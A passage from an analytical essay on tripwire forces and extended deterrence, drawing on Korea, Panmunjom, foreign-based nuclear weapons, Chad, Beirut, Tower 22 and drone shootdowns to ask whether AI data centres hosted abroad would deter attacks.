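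Weathersby has a better argument that Stalin doubted American will, and it does not depend on Acheson's speech. In mid-December 1949 Stalin refused Mao a new treaty because he feared it would give the Americans a pretext to reopen the settlement of 1945. Late that month the American government adopted a secret policy paper, NSC 48, that drew the same defence perimeter as Acheson's speech. On 6 January, six days before Acheson spoke, Stalin told Mao that he was ready to sign a new treaty. In the same weeks he pushed the Japanese communists to be more aggressive and recognised Ho Chi Minh's government in Vietnam. Something had persuaded him that the Americans were pulling back from the Asian mainland, and Weathersby suspects that a spy had passed him the paper. She names the British diplomat Donald Maclean, who had left Washington in 1948. Another Soviet agent, Kim Philby, was working there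 by late 1949, but nobody has shown that Stalin saw the document.

Even so, Stalin never concluded that the Americans would stay out. On 21 June, four days before the invasion, he refused to let Soviet sailors crew the ships that would land North Korean troops, because it might give the United States a pretext to intervene. He seems to have believed that the Americans would be reluctant and slow, and that the war would be over in a few days, before they decided to fight. That belief combines both explanations, doubt about the patron's will and confidence in a quick victory. A quick victory makes the patron's will matter less, unless the patron would fight to reverse the result.

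Stalin also protected himself in case the Americans intervened. He told Kim that Soviet forces would not take part, especially if the Americans came, and that any reinforcements would have to be Chinese. Planning a short war made an American response less likely, and having others fight it reduced the harm a response would do to the Soviet Union.

None of this is a good test of a tripwire in Schelling's sense. The Americans left in the South were advisers scattered among South Korean units, with no treaty behind them, and Washington had made a point of withdrawing. In his telegram, Tunkin discusses what they could do for the South's army but not what would follow if the North killed them. This gives Poast and Reiter some support, since the people a tripwire is supposed to frighten apparently did not think of it. But they might have done so if an American battalion had been stationed on the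 main road to Seoul, backed by a public promise. In March 1949, by contrast, Stalin believed that Americans made up a quarter of the troops in the South. A force that size could have helped defend the South as well as served as a tripwire, so his refusal cannot show which of the two he feared.

### Why Truman fought

The United States intervened within days of the North Korean invasion, though it had only about 500 soldiers in the country. If the danger to those soldiers had compelled Truman to intervene, we would expect him and his advisers to have mentioned it.

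Truman and his senior officials met at Blair House on the evening of 25 June. According to the official memorandum of the meeting, in the U.S. Department of State's *Korean Situation* (1950), Acheson proposed air cover for evacuating American women and children from Seoul, with authority to destroy any North Korean tanks or aircraft that interfered, and Truman approved it. The wider reasons given for acting did not concern the safety of Americans in Korea. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had to draw the line somewhere and Korea was as good a place as any. Admiral Forrest Sherman called Korea a strategic threat to Japan, and the Air Force secretary, Thomas Finletter, compared the moment with the years between the world wars. The American military advisers in Korea came up once, when Sherman suggested sending more. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary,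 opposed using ground troops, and Bradley and the Army secretary had doubts.

The following night Truman ordered the Navy and Air Force to give the South full support below the parallel. A second memorandum titled *Korean Situation* (U.S. Department of State, 1950) records Acheson arguing that it was important to act even if the effort failed, and Johnson saying the action would save the situation even if they lost Korea. Truman repeated that he was acting for the United Nations, whose Security Council had called on the North to withdraw, and added that he did not want to go to war. The memorandum records no mention of the safety of American soldiers.

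On 27 June 1950, Truman briefed leaders of Congress. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Notes on Meeting in Cabinet Room at the White House* (1950), Representative Charles Eaton asked whether the United States was now committed to defend South Korea, and Truman said his public statement made this clear. He had committed the country only after the attack. On 30 June, after General Douglas MacArthur reported from the front that the South Koreans could not hold without American ground troops, Truman sent them.

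These memoranda are summaries and may omit concerns that someone voiced about the advisers. But if the advisers' fate had driven the decision, it would be strange for the records of three meetings not to mention it, when those meetings covered Formosa, Indochina, Iran and the supply of recoilless rifles. The evacuation explains the first, narrow use of air power. Truman went to war because he thought that letting the attack succeed would invite others. Schelling put this concern for reputation at the centre of his theory, and here it led the United States to intervene even though it had almost no garrison in South Korea.

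An American response was therefore likely in June 1950, as it turned out, but the prospect did not deter the attack because Stalin thought it unlikely. He had also made a response more likely by approving a larger invasion. The original plan began with a local fight at Ongjin, partly to disguise who had started the war. On 21 June Kim reported that the South had learned of the attack, and Stalin let him strike along the whole border instead. Weathersby thinks Stalin failed to see how an invasion on that scale would look to governments that remembered 1939 and 1941. Poast and Reiter add that reports of American casualties did not make him hesitate. But in his telegram of 1 July, as Weathersby quotes it, Stalin asked about American air raids and did not mention American dead, and Truman had already committed troops by then.

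### A treaty and a division in the way

The fighting ended in July 1953 close to where it had begun. Rhee, who had wanted to fight on until he controlled the whole country, demanded a defence treaty in return for tolerating the armistice, and the United States and South Korea signed one that October. It binds each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which lets the American president and Congress decide what to do. The Senate added an understanding that the United States would help only against an external armed attack, so that Rhee could not start a war and then invoke the treaty. The same terms would apply to a strike on the AI data centres that companies now plan to build in South Korea.

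For half a century, a large American ground force backed the treaty with South Korea. In the 1960s the force numbered around 60,000, and American soldiers held part of the front line. President Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two divisions in 1971. The other, the 2nd Infantry Division, kept its main camps around Dongducheon and Uijeongbu, between the border and Seoul, on the routes that an invading army would most likely use. An attacker would have had to fight Americans to reach the capital, some 50 kilometres from the border. President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw the ground troops, but he gave up the plan two years later, after American intelligence had sharply raised its estimate of the North Korean army's strength.

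In 2003 the United States and South Korea began planning to move most American troops south of Seoul. Their headquarters opened in 2018 at Camp Humphreys, about 65 kilometres south of the city, while an artillery brigade stayed north of Seoul. American commanders disliked the word tripwire, which suggested that their soldiers were there to die, and argued that units outside the range of most of the North's artillery would survive to fight. The South Korean prime minister, Goh Kun, asked Washington in 2003 to keep the tripwire where it was. Some South Koreans suspected that the United States would find it easier to bomb the North's nuclear sites once American troops were out of reach.

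Poast and Reiter would have a patron make this choice, replacing soldiers who are certain to die early with soldiers who can affect the battle. How much the present American force could affect a battle is open to argument. South Korea now has about 450,000 troops and far better equipment than the North. In a 2021 study that Poast and Reiter cite, RAND, an American research organisation, called the American force modest and thought an attack most likely if the North came to believe it could win in seven days, before reinforcements arrived. The North has not invaded since 1953, but the treaty, the garrison, the South's army and American nuclear weapons all changed in those years, and the Northern archives that could show which of them mattered are closed.

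### The tree at Panmunjom

American soldiers were killed at the border after the armistice, and the killings of 18 August 1976 tested how the United States would respond. They took place at Panmunjom, the small border compound where the two sides meet, and where guards from both sides then moved freely. A work party under American officers went to trim a poplar that blocked the view between two guard posts. North Korean soldiers ordered them to stop, then attacked with clubs and the party's own axes, killing Captain Arthur Bonifas and First Lieutenant Mark Barrett.

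President Gerald Ford's advisers considered military retaliation, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted a harsher response than Ford chose. Three days after the killings, engineers returned and cut the tree down. Infantry and South Korean special forces guarded them, attack helicopters and B-52 bombers flew within range of North Korean radar, and an aircraft carrier stood offshore. The North did not interfere, and nobody fired a shot. Kim Il Sung sent a message calling the incident regrettable, and the two sides then divided the compound to keep their guards apart.

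Schelling had written that the Berlin garrison could die in a way that guaranteed the action would not stop there. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at Panmunjom, the United States cut down a tree there in a show of force that included B-52s, and went no further. Schelling had a different case in mind, since the North was not invading and far fewer soldiers died than if a battalion had been lost. Ford could treat the killings as a crime at a guard post, and a larger response would have risked a war with Seoul in artillery range. The deaths did oblige him to show that the Americans would not be driven out of Panmunjom. A rival could reasonably have concluded that it would survive killing a few Americans, though it is unlikely to have welcomed the B-52s.

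### The force in 2026

The United States has kept about 28,500 troops in South Korea since 2008, when the two governments halted a plan to cut the number to 25,000. The troops' stated purpose is to deter a North Korean attack and to defeat one if it comes. Washington increasingly wants to use them for other purposes. General Xavier Brunson, who took command in December 2024, has compared South Korea to a fixed aircraft carrier between Japan and China. In 2025 the Army sent Patriot missile crews from the peninsula to the Middle East, where they helped defend the American base at Al Udeid in Qatar against Iranian missiles.

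In May 2025 the Pentagon denied press reports that it was considering withdrawing about 4,500 soldiers from South Korea. The defence authorisation act signed that December bars the Pentagon from using the act's money to cut the force there below 28,500 unless it certifies to Congress that the cut serves the national interest. The Pentagon's *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026 nevertheless described South Korea as able to take the main responsibility for deterring the North, with critical but more limited American support.

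South Korean governments worry both that American forces will leave and that, if they stay, they will involve the country in a war with China. In a joint statement of January 2006, Seoul accepted that the United States might use its forces in Korea elsewhere, and Washington accepted that South Korea would not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will. The statement does not cover what China might do. If American aircraft flew from Osan, the main American air base in the country, during a war over Taiwan, China would have a reason to strike the base even if it did not want South Korea itself. In the earlier calculation, this adds to the target value of the American forces, which rises with every task they take on beyond the peninsula.

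## Nuclear weapons based in other countries, 1945 to 2000

The garrisons in Berlin and South Korea put many soldiers at risk but contained little that a rival would have attacked for its own sake. Nuclear weapons on an ally's soil are more like a data centre, because they are very valuable and a few people can look after them.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between them placed nuclear weapons in more than 20 countries during the Cold War. The best-known deployments are the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the American missiles in Turkey, both part of the 1962 crisis. Others were much larger. The United States had about 1,000 warheads in South Korea by the mid-1960s, according to Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*.

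Security around these weapons could be thin. *Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons*, Sorg's 2023 dissertation, reports that the American congressman Chet Holifield and his colleagues found aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs standing in the open on a German airfield in late 1960, ready to take off within 15 minutes. One American officer, often young and on a first posting, guarded two aircraft at a time in eight-hour shifts. If somebody tried to use a bomb without authority, he was to alert his superiors over a telephone controlled by the host country's personnel. More than 200,000 American troops were also stationed in West Germany, but one officer for every two aircraft did not amount to a garrison at the airfield.

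### A commitment and a target

The weapons' storage sites were a sunk cost, as in Quek's example of a nuclear base, and the weapons might also tie the patron's hands. A Soviet army advancing through West Germany would have reached American depots within days, forcing the president to decide whether to remove the bombs, destroy them, use them or let the enemy capture them. He would much rather have put off that decision. If Soviet leaders foresaw this, the depots raised the response probability.

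The weapons' exposure also gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike them first. An aircraft that could bomb a Soviet base within the hour was worth destroying on the ground, but only if war was coming anyway, because otherwise the attack would have started the war that the Soviet Union feared. Nuclear weapons therefore add little to a site's value as a target in peacetime but much more in a crisis, when each side suspects that the other is about to attack. Keeping aircraft at 15 minutes' readiness made them harder to destroy on the ground, but it also gave Soviet commanders less time to decide whether an attack had begun.

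Nuclear weapons abroad seldom provoked a rival to this extent. *The Historical Rarity of Foreign-Deployed Nuclear Weapon Crises*, an article in *Security Studies*, argues that this is because few deployments threatened their target enough to make it act forcefully. Cuba was an exception. Sorg points out that the military value of American weapons abroad had already fallen a good deal by the late 1950s, as the United States acquired intercontinental missiles and missile submarines. Even after a Soviet strike on every depot in Europe, the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union from elsewhere, so the Soviet Union had less to gain from such a strike than the number of bombs suggests.

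### Treaties and bombs compared

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser tried to measure whether the weapons protected their hosts. They searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known foreign nuclear deployment between 1945 and 2000, and found 23. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), they then tested whether rivals attacked host countries less often than other countries between 1950 and 2000, and separately whether rivals attacked countries with a nuclear-armed ally less often.

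Countries formally allied with a nuclear state faced a much lower risk of attack. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory did not lower the risk any further. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, a summary of the research for general readers, calls the difference in risk between hosts and other countries statistically negligible. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many countries without the weapons. The research also found that alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks far better than ordinary alliances, so the patron's arsenal still mattered. It concludes that a defence commitment backed by nuclear weapons kept elsewhere works as well as one backed by bombs in the host country.

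In signalling terms, they treat a public alliance as hand-tying and a deployment as a sunk cost, and find that the deterrence came from hand-tying. In Quek's experiments, however, large sunk costs did make a commitment more believable. Quek calls the evidence on costly signals mixed, citing their study among others, and notes that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sinking costs when they send such signals. People in an experiment also read about a payment in isolation, whereas a Soviet official looking at Italy already knew that it belonged to NATO.

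South Korea's history is at least consistent with the finding. American nuclear weapons arrived in 1958 and left in 1991, while the 1953 defence treaty remained in force throughout. The North has not invaded since the 1953 armistice, with or without the weapons in the South. It did send commandos to kill the South's president in 1968, when hundreds of warheads were in the country.

A finding of no difference also has two possible explanations under the condition set out at the start, that an asset helps only if the extra punishment the rival expects outweighs the extra prize. The weapons may have changed neither the expected punishment nor the prize. Or they may have raised both by about the same amount, so that the patron's commitment did grow stronger but the weapons' value as a target cancelled out the benefit. The first explanation is more plausible for nuclear weapons, because so few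 deployments led to a crisis. Data centres might lead to crises more often.

### Where patrons put the weapons

Governments do not choose host countries at random. If they choose the countries in most danger, a simple comparison of hosts with other countries can make the weapons look useless even when they work. Suppose that, without the weapons, endangered countries face a 4 per cent chance of attack each year and safe countries 2 per cent. If the patron puts weapons only in the endangered countries and the weapons halve the risk, both groups face a 2 per cent chance of attack, and a researcher who compares them finds no effect. This selection problem affects most research on deterrence.

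In a companion article, *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser found that protecting allies and projecting power abroad weighed most heavily in the choice of hosts. Patrons apparently did send weapons where they saw a need for protection, so the problem affects Fuhrmann and Sechser's other study. Researchers can adjust for dangers they can measure, such as a hostile neighbour's strength or a history of disputes, but not for secret warnings given to a president.

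Sorg reached a different conclusion about the choice of hosts. Using new data on only American deployments, in 14 host countries, he found little evidence that extended deterrence explained them. The evidence fitted better with power projection and an effort to keep allies from acting independently of the United States. If he is right, danger influenced the choice of hosts less than the objection assumes, and Fuhrmann and Sechser's result is harder to explain away. The two studies cover different sets of deployments, and they may measure the need for protection differently.

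The favourable finding on alliances has the same weakness. Campbell (2019) argues that most research treats alliances as unrelated to the risk of conflict, although that risk influences who forms them. If a patron avoids countries likely to drag it into a war, it will end up with peaceful allies and its treaties will look more protective than they are, whereas seeking out threatened countries will make them look less protective.

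Attacks are also rare, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. Suppose the data cover 400 country-years of hosting, where a country-year is one country for one year, and that each host would face a 2 per cent risk of attack a year without the weapons. We would expect eight attacks without the weapons, and four if the weapons halved the risk. But even if the weapons did nothing, there would be four or fewer attacks about one time in ten by chance, so a researcher who counted four could not confidently credit the weapons. A finding of "no measurable difference" is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, or some harm. Far more countries had a nuclear ally than hosted nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why an effect of alliances is easier to detect.

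With so few attacks, the definition of an attack also matters. American nuclear weapons were on Taiwan by early 1958, and that August China bombarded Quemoy. A researcher could reasonably count this either as an attack on a host country or as a fight over an outlying island that the weapons did not cover.

Alliances and nuclear deployments usually come together, and Fuhrmann and Sechser deal with this most directly by estimating the effect of each separately. Isolating the effect of the weapons means comparing allies that hosted them, such as Italy, with allies that did not, such as Norway, which refused to have them in peacetime. Nobody attacked either country. If the treaty alone was enough to deter an attack, the bombs in Italy could not have added any deterrence. In that case, the result supports the claim that bombs add little to a strong treaty, but it doesn't show what they would do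 for a partner without one. Spain and Morocco hosted American bombs without a mutual defence treaty, but there were too few such hosts for a firm answer.

Secrecy may have weakened the signal as well. From the late 1950s, the United States would neither confirm nor deny where its nuclear weapons were, and researchers learned of some deployments only when archives opened. A weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, so any secret deployments on the list would pull the average effect towards zero, though Soviet intelligence probably knew about the large European sites. Companies and governments announce data centres publicly, so they do not raise this problem.

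A more technical objection is that many studies of deterrence use statistical methods which assume that a change in one factor always pushes the chance of war in the same direction. Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a model of extended deterrence to show that this assumption often fails. A very weak patron gives way, so there is no war. A moderately strong patron fights, but may not look strong enough to deter the attack. A very strong patron deters it. Averaging the three cases could therefore make strength seem almost irrelevant.

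In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser raise a related problem for research on crises in which a state uses nuclear threats to make another change its conduct. A state that expects to lose can back down early, so recorded crises tend to involve well-matched opponents, and their outcomes are weak evidence of what the weapons achieved. Fuhrmann and Sechser avoid the worst of this problem because they compared hosts with other countries and did not look only at crises.

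Their result also does not cover everything a patron might station abroad. *Being There*, a working paper on American force posture, cites research by Erik Gartzke and Koji Kagotani and reports that extended deterrence succeeds more often when the defender puts a substantial part of its military strength on the ally's territory. This agrees with Poast and Reiter's view that forces deter if they can affect the battle. Bombs guarded by a single officer help the host hold its border only if the patron is willing to use them.

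### What the host needs to believe

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, later wrote that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. As in Berlin, a small chance of a ruinous response can outweigh what an attacker hopes to gain, but a host given the same odds expects its protector to abandon it 19 times out of 20.

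Reassurance differs from deterrence in that it concerns the host's beliefs rather than the rival's. Good Authority's *Biden's in Europe to reassure nervous allies* describes it as reminding allies that the original promise still holds and that the patron can keep it. West Germany needed a great deal of reassurance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) recounts that its government could not accept complete dependence on the United States, especially as any escalation would have destroyed German territory. NATO responded with nuclear sharing, under which American bombs stay in American custody in peacetime and the host's aircraft would carry some of them in a war. A deployment could thus keep an ally content, and perhaps keep it from building its own bomb, without making an attack any less likely.

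In *Trivial Tripwires?*, Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg assume that allies want evidence of both resolve and capability, and compare how well four kinds of military activity reassure them. Tripwires show resolve but add little strength. Fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, provide both resolve and capability. Offshore forces add capability with less risk to the patron's troops, while brief demonstrations, such as a visit or an exercise, offer less of both. The evidence comes largely from surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, who felt safest with fighting forces.

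In *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro doubts that these results apply outside Europe. She argues that whether a force is a tripwire depends on the danger to its members, not their number, and that a deployment's capability can be judged only against the enemy's, which in Asia means China's. She also rejects the assumption that brief operations carry little risk in Asia. All three points concern how the study sorts the deployments, so they bear on its explanation more than on what the Baltic experts wanted.

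Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's *Rethinking Reassurance*, written when Poland was asking for a permanent American base, argues that drones and ship-based air defences could reassure allies better than vulnerable ground troops, because a president would have less reason to withdraw them in a crisis. Schelling would have found this conclusion odd. Former Baltic officials told Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg that American "skin in the game" raised their confidence, but that advanced weapons did too. The argument depends on what the equipment can do, since air defences remain useful to the host in a war, while a machine that cannot fight offers only the hope that its owner will care about losing it.

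The evidence from public opinion is less consistent. In *Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (*European Journal of International Relations*), Suh (2025) ran a survey experiment that randomly varied what South Korean citizens read and then compared their answers. Conventional military signals, nuclear signals and diplomatic statements of support all made respondents feel safer from North Korean aggression, but American diplomatic proposals to the North did not. The effect of statements alone fits Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding that public promises matter, although Suh measured how safe people felt in a hypothetical crisis, not whether Pyongyang would hold back.

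Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig analysed survey data and ran an experiment on troop and weapon withdrawals in Germany and deployments in the Czech Republic. Nuclear and conventional deployments made citizens feel less need for national defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. A host whose voters react this way may spend less on its own forces, and so become easier to attack, while remaining unsure that its patron would defend it.

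## Dead soldiers and destroyed machines: what makes a patron respond

A tripwire force is meant to deter attack because its soldiers' deaths would anger the patron's public and put the patron's reputation at stake. A missile can wreck a data centre without killing anyone, because even a large data centre may need only a few dozen people on a shift. A patron that counts on its chips to protect a host may therefore be expecting a reaction that only deaths produce.

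### Asking voters

Political scientists have tested the theory's claims about the public with survey experiments about invented crises. In Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a foreign country invades its neighbour, and the American president either stays out or gets involved and then backs down. In the most severe version, he sends troops, 20 Americans die, and he withdraws. Respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened or fought and then backed down than of one who stayed out.

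In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Matthew Slack (2018), an American Air Force officer, takes this as a sign that even a few deaths make retreat politically damaging for a leader. He also points out that Tomz's scenario does not closely match a tripwire. The 20 Americans die while carrying out a threat that the president chose to make, whereas a tripwire force would die in the opening attack, before the president had decided anything. Tomz also measured how voters judge a leader who backs down, not whether they want to go to war.

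Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire itself in a survey. They described an early version in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay, and showed each of them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Fifteen features of the scenarios varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

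| Feature of the scenario | Change in support for American intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country, compared with none | about +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of American troops, compared with none | about +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | about +5 points |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | about +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success, compared with near certainty | about −6 points |
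| Probable failure, compared with near certainty | about −15 points |
| Several thousand American casualties expected, compared with several hundred | about −8 points |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected, compared with several hundred | about −17 points |

Stationing a few thousand troops raised support for intervention as much as stationing tens of thousands, as tripwire theory would predict, but both effects were small. If 45 people in 100 would have supported intervention without any troops in the country, about 48 would have supported it with them. A rival that could inflict heavy losses would reduce voters' support by far more than the garrison raised it.

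The troops in these scenarios were in the country, but the attacker had not hit them. Musgrave and Ward said direct attacks on troops should be studied next, and in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) they asked Americans about them. Such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation. Their article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, *The tripwire effect* (2023), used a conjoint experiment and vignettes, short stories in which the researchers change one or two details. It concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

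The finding about revenge suggests that a data centre may not deter attack as a garrison does, because a strike on an almost empty building may leave very few victims to avenge. Concern for reputation could still apply to buildings as well as soldiers, since a government that lets a rival burn its companies' property might look weak.

These experiments probably understate the effect of real deaths. Someone answering questions for a small payment does not see coffins coming home or hear a president speak at a funeral. Public opinion also does not decide alone whether a patron responds, since Truman went to war in 1950 without waiting for a poll. But Ward reports that when researchers and officials met in Cambridge to discuss NATO's forces in the Baltic states, both groups were also sceptical that a small force could deter Russia cheaply. The officials wanted more troops there and more effort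 to prepare the public for the costs of a war.

### French soldiers in Chad

Slack makes the strongest case that tripwires work without nuclear weapons behind them. He argues that, because of nationalism, when a foreign army kills a country's soldiers, people who never met the dead feel attacked themselves. He cites evidence from the Second World War that Britons who had escaped the bombing supported raids on German cities even more than those who had suffered it. The anger enlarges the part of the public that cares most about national honour, and these people punish a leader who backs down. Both dictators and elected presidents have to reckon with them. Since every government knows nationalism from its own population, a rival can understand the warning without studying the patron's politics.

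The patron must also be able to send enough troops afterwards to prevent the attacker from keeping what it seizes. Slack argues that Greece could not do this, and its soldiers on Cyprus did not deter Turkey from invading in 1974. He agrees with Poast and Reiter that the attacker has to expect to lose the ground in the end, but unlike them, he thinks most of the force needed to drive it out can arrive later.

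Slack's best case is Chad, a former French colony in central Africa. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, claimed a strip of land along Chad's northern border and supported rebels in the north. France sent troops to Chad and withdrew them several times between 1978 and 1987, so Slack could compare what Libya did each time. He defines conventional war as using uniformed ground troops to take and hold territory. Indirect aggression includes blockades and deniable attacks through proxies, and nonmilitary aggression includes propaganda or giving rebels a refuge.

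| Year | What France did | Libya's strategy before | Libya's strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Sent a large force | Conventional war | Indirect aggression |
| 1980 | Withdrew it | Nonmilitary aggression | Conventional war |
| 1983 | Sent a tripwire force | Conventional war | Nonmilitary aggression |
| 1984 | Withdrew it | Nonmilitary aggression | Indirect aggression, then conventional war |
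| 1986 | Sent a tripwire force | Conventional war | Nonmilitary aggression |

After the French left in 1980, Libya conquered Chad in less than ten weeks. Throughout these years France had much greater military power than Libya, even allowing for distance, as well as bases nearby and a long record of intervening in Africa. Neither these advantages nor French verbal warnings stopped Libya when French soldiers were absent. Slack concludes that the soldiers' presence was what deterred Libya.

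This is better evidence than Berlin offers, because the force came and went while the rival stayed the same. But France chose when to send it. France may have sent troops when it had decided to fight for Chad and withdrawn them when it had not, so Gaddafi may have been responding to French intentions that he could have learned in other ways. The French force may also have been strong enough to affect the fighting. Slack calls a force a tripwire if the attacker outnumbers it by at least eight to one, counting attacking troops who could arrive within weeks as well as those already there. In 1983 France sent about 3,000 soldiers with combat aircraft, which Poast and Reiter could reasonably call a fighting force.

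French losses in Chad did not lead to war with Libya either. In January 1984 rebels allied with Libya shot down a French Jaguar aircraft and killed its pilot. France responded by moving the line it would defend about 100 kilometres north. In September 1987, after Chadian troops had raided an air base inside Libya, Libyan bombers attacked the Chadian capital, N'Djamena, where French troops were stationed. A French missile battery shot down one bomber, and France went no further. Slack notes that the Chadian offensive made Libya willing to risk war with France by attacking places where French troops were. A host that feels protected may take risks that endanger the patron's people.

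Libya also found ways around the French, and Slack's theory covers only invasions that take and hold ground. He treats shelling and air strikes as a separate kind of attack, which a tripwire may not prevent. A missile fired at a data centre would be an attack of that kind, so even if Slack is right about Chad, his argument gives little reason to expect a tripwire to deter it.

### Beirut and Jordan

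In October 1983 about 1,600 American Marines were in Beirut in a multinational force meant to steady the Lebanese government during a civil war. On 23 October a suicide bomber drove a truck into their barracks at the airport and killed 241 American servicemen, twelve times as many as in Tomz's scenario. Another bomber killed 58 French soldiers a few minutes later. Investigators traced the attack to Lebanese militants with Iranian backing.

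President Ronald Reagan told Americans four days later that leaving Lebanon would encourage terrorists. His advisers discussed a joint air strike with France on a militant base in the Bekaa Valley, but French aircraft bombed the area alone in November. American aircraft attacked Syrian positions in December after Syrian forces fired on US reconnaissance flights. In February 1984 Reagan moved the Marines to ships offshore. Nine months later he won 49 of the 50 states, so backing down did him little harm with voters.

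The Marines in Beirut were not a tripwire in Schelling's sense. They were not there to deter an invasion, the United States had no treaty with Lebanon, and the attackers were not uniformed soldiers. Slack's mechanism requires the soldiers of one state to attack those of another, so he could exclude the case. But the bombing shows that deaths may also persuade a patron to leave if the stakes are small and it has no good target. Some enemies of the United States drew that conclusion, and Osama bin Laden mocked the withdrawal in his 1996 declaration of war on the country.

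The deaths of American soldiers in January 2024 did bring a military response. Since October 2023, during the war in Gaza, militias backed by Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times. The attacks had wounded dozens of soldiers, and the United States had replied with a few limited air strikes. On 28 January a drone hit Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three Army reservists and injuring more than 40 other people.

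On 2 February American aircraft, including B-1 bombers that had flown from the United States, hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria belonging to the militias and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Five days later an American drone killed a commander of Kataib Hezbollah, one of the militias, in Baghdad. President Joe Biden held Iran responsible for supplying the weapons but did not attack Iran itself, and said he did not want a wider war. Attacks on American forces in Iraq and Syria then largely stopped for several months. Kataib Hezbollah had announced on 30 January, three days before the American strikes, that it was suspending its attacks, presumably because it or its Iranian sponsors expected a heavy response.

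The three deaths thus drew a response that more than 150 earlier attacks had not, and a group responsible for them became more careful. But the punishment mainly hit the militias rather than Iran, which had armed them. Iran could have learned that it would face limited punishment for American deaths as long as someone else launched the drone.

### Aircraft with and without crews

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of deaths. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) held the other details constant. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries, an American ally and a neighbour with which it had a territorial dispute. The neighbour had used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory.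 Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing a strike would be exactly the three that lost a crew would have been 1 in 35. Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg relied more on what the players said than on statistics. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

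Most of the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would encourage another attack. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, and shows of force. The teams that had lost a crew also tried to avoid a larger war. One chose to destroy a single missile launcher, and another targeted hangars because it expected few people to die there.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers and asked them to choose among five responses, from no action to an air strike on the missile site. They again chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when they read that the pilot had survived. This may be slightly encouraging for data centres, since it suggests that people do not have to die for their presence to affect the response.

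The games are a limited guide to what a government would do. The players were soldiers, airmen and defence officials who knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and presidents have other things to consider. The Predator was also cheap, at a little over $4 million compared with $17 million for the MC-12. One player called it "mostly disposable", while another said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft the United States might send special forces or carry out a strike. A large data centre costs far more than either aircraft, in the billions of dollars.

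Lin-Greenberg welcomes the mild response to drone losses because it keeps crises small. In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes drones as adding new rungs to the ladder of escalation. But the same restraint weakens deterrence. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down drones because they expected little retaliation. If rivals reason the same way about data centres, a patron known for ignoring the loss of machines will lose more of them.

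His historical examples support the distinction, though less clearly than the games do. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but not Turkey, a NATO member. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Richard Nixon decided against a strike.

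### Iran and the United States in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then cancelled them that evening. He wrote the next day that he had learned that about 150 people might die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States retaliated with new sanctions and a cyberattack that damaged a database Iran had used to plan attacks on tankers.

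The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the absence of war to the aircraft being a drone. Trump's own explanation supports this, but he had approved the strikes before he changed his mind, and several of his senior advisers supported them. John Bolton, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that the reversal was the most irrational thing he had seen a president do. A rival therefore could not have been sure in advance that destroying an expensive machine would be safe.

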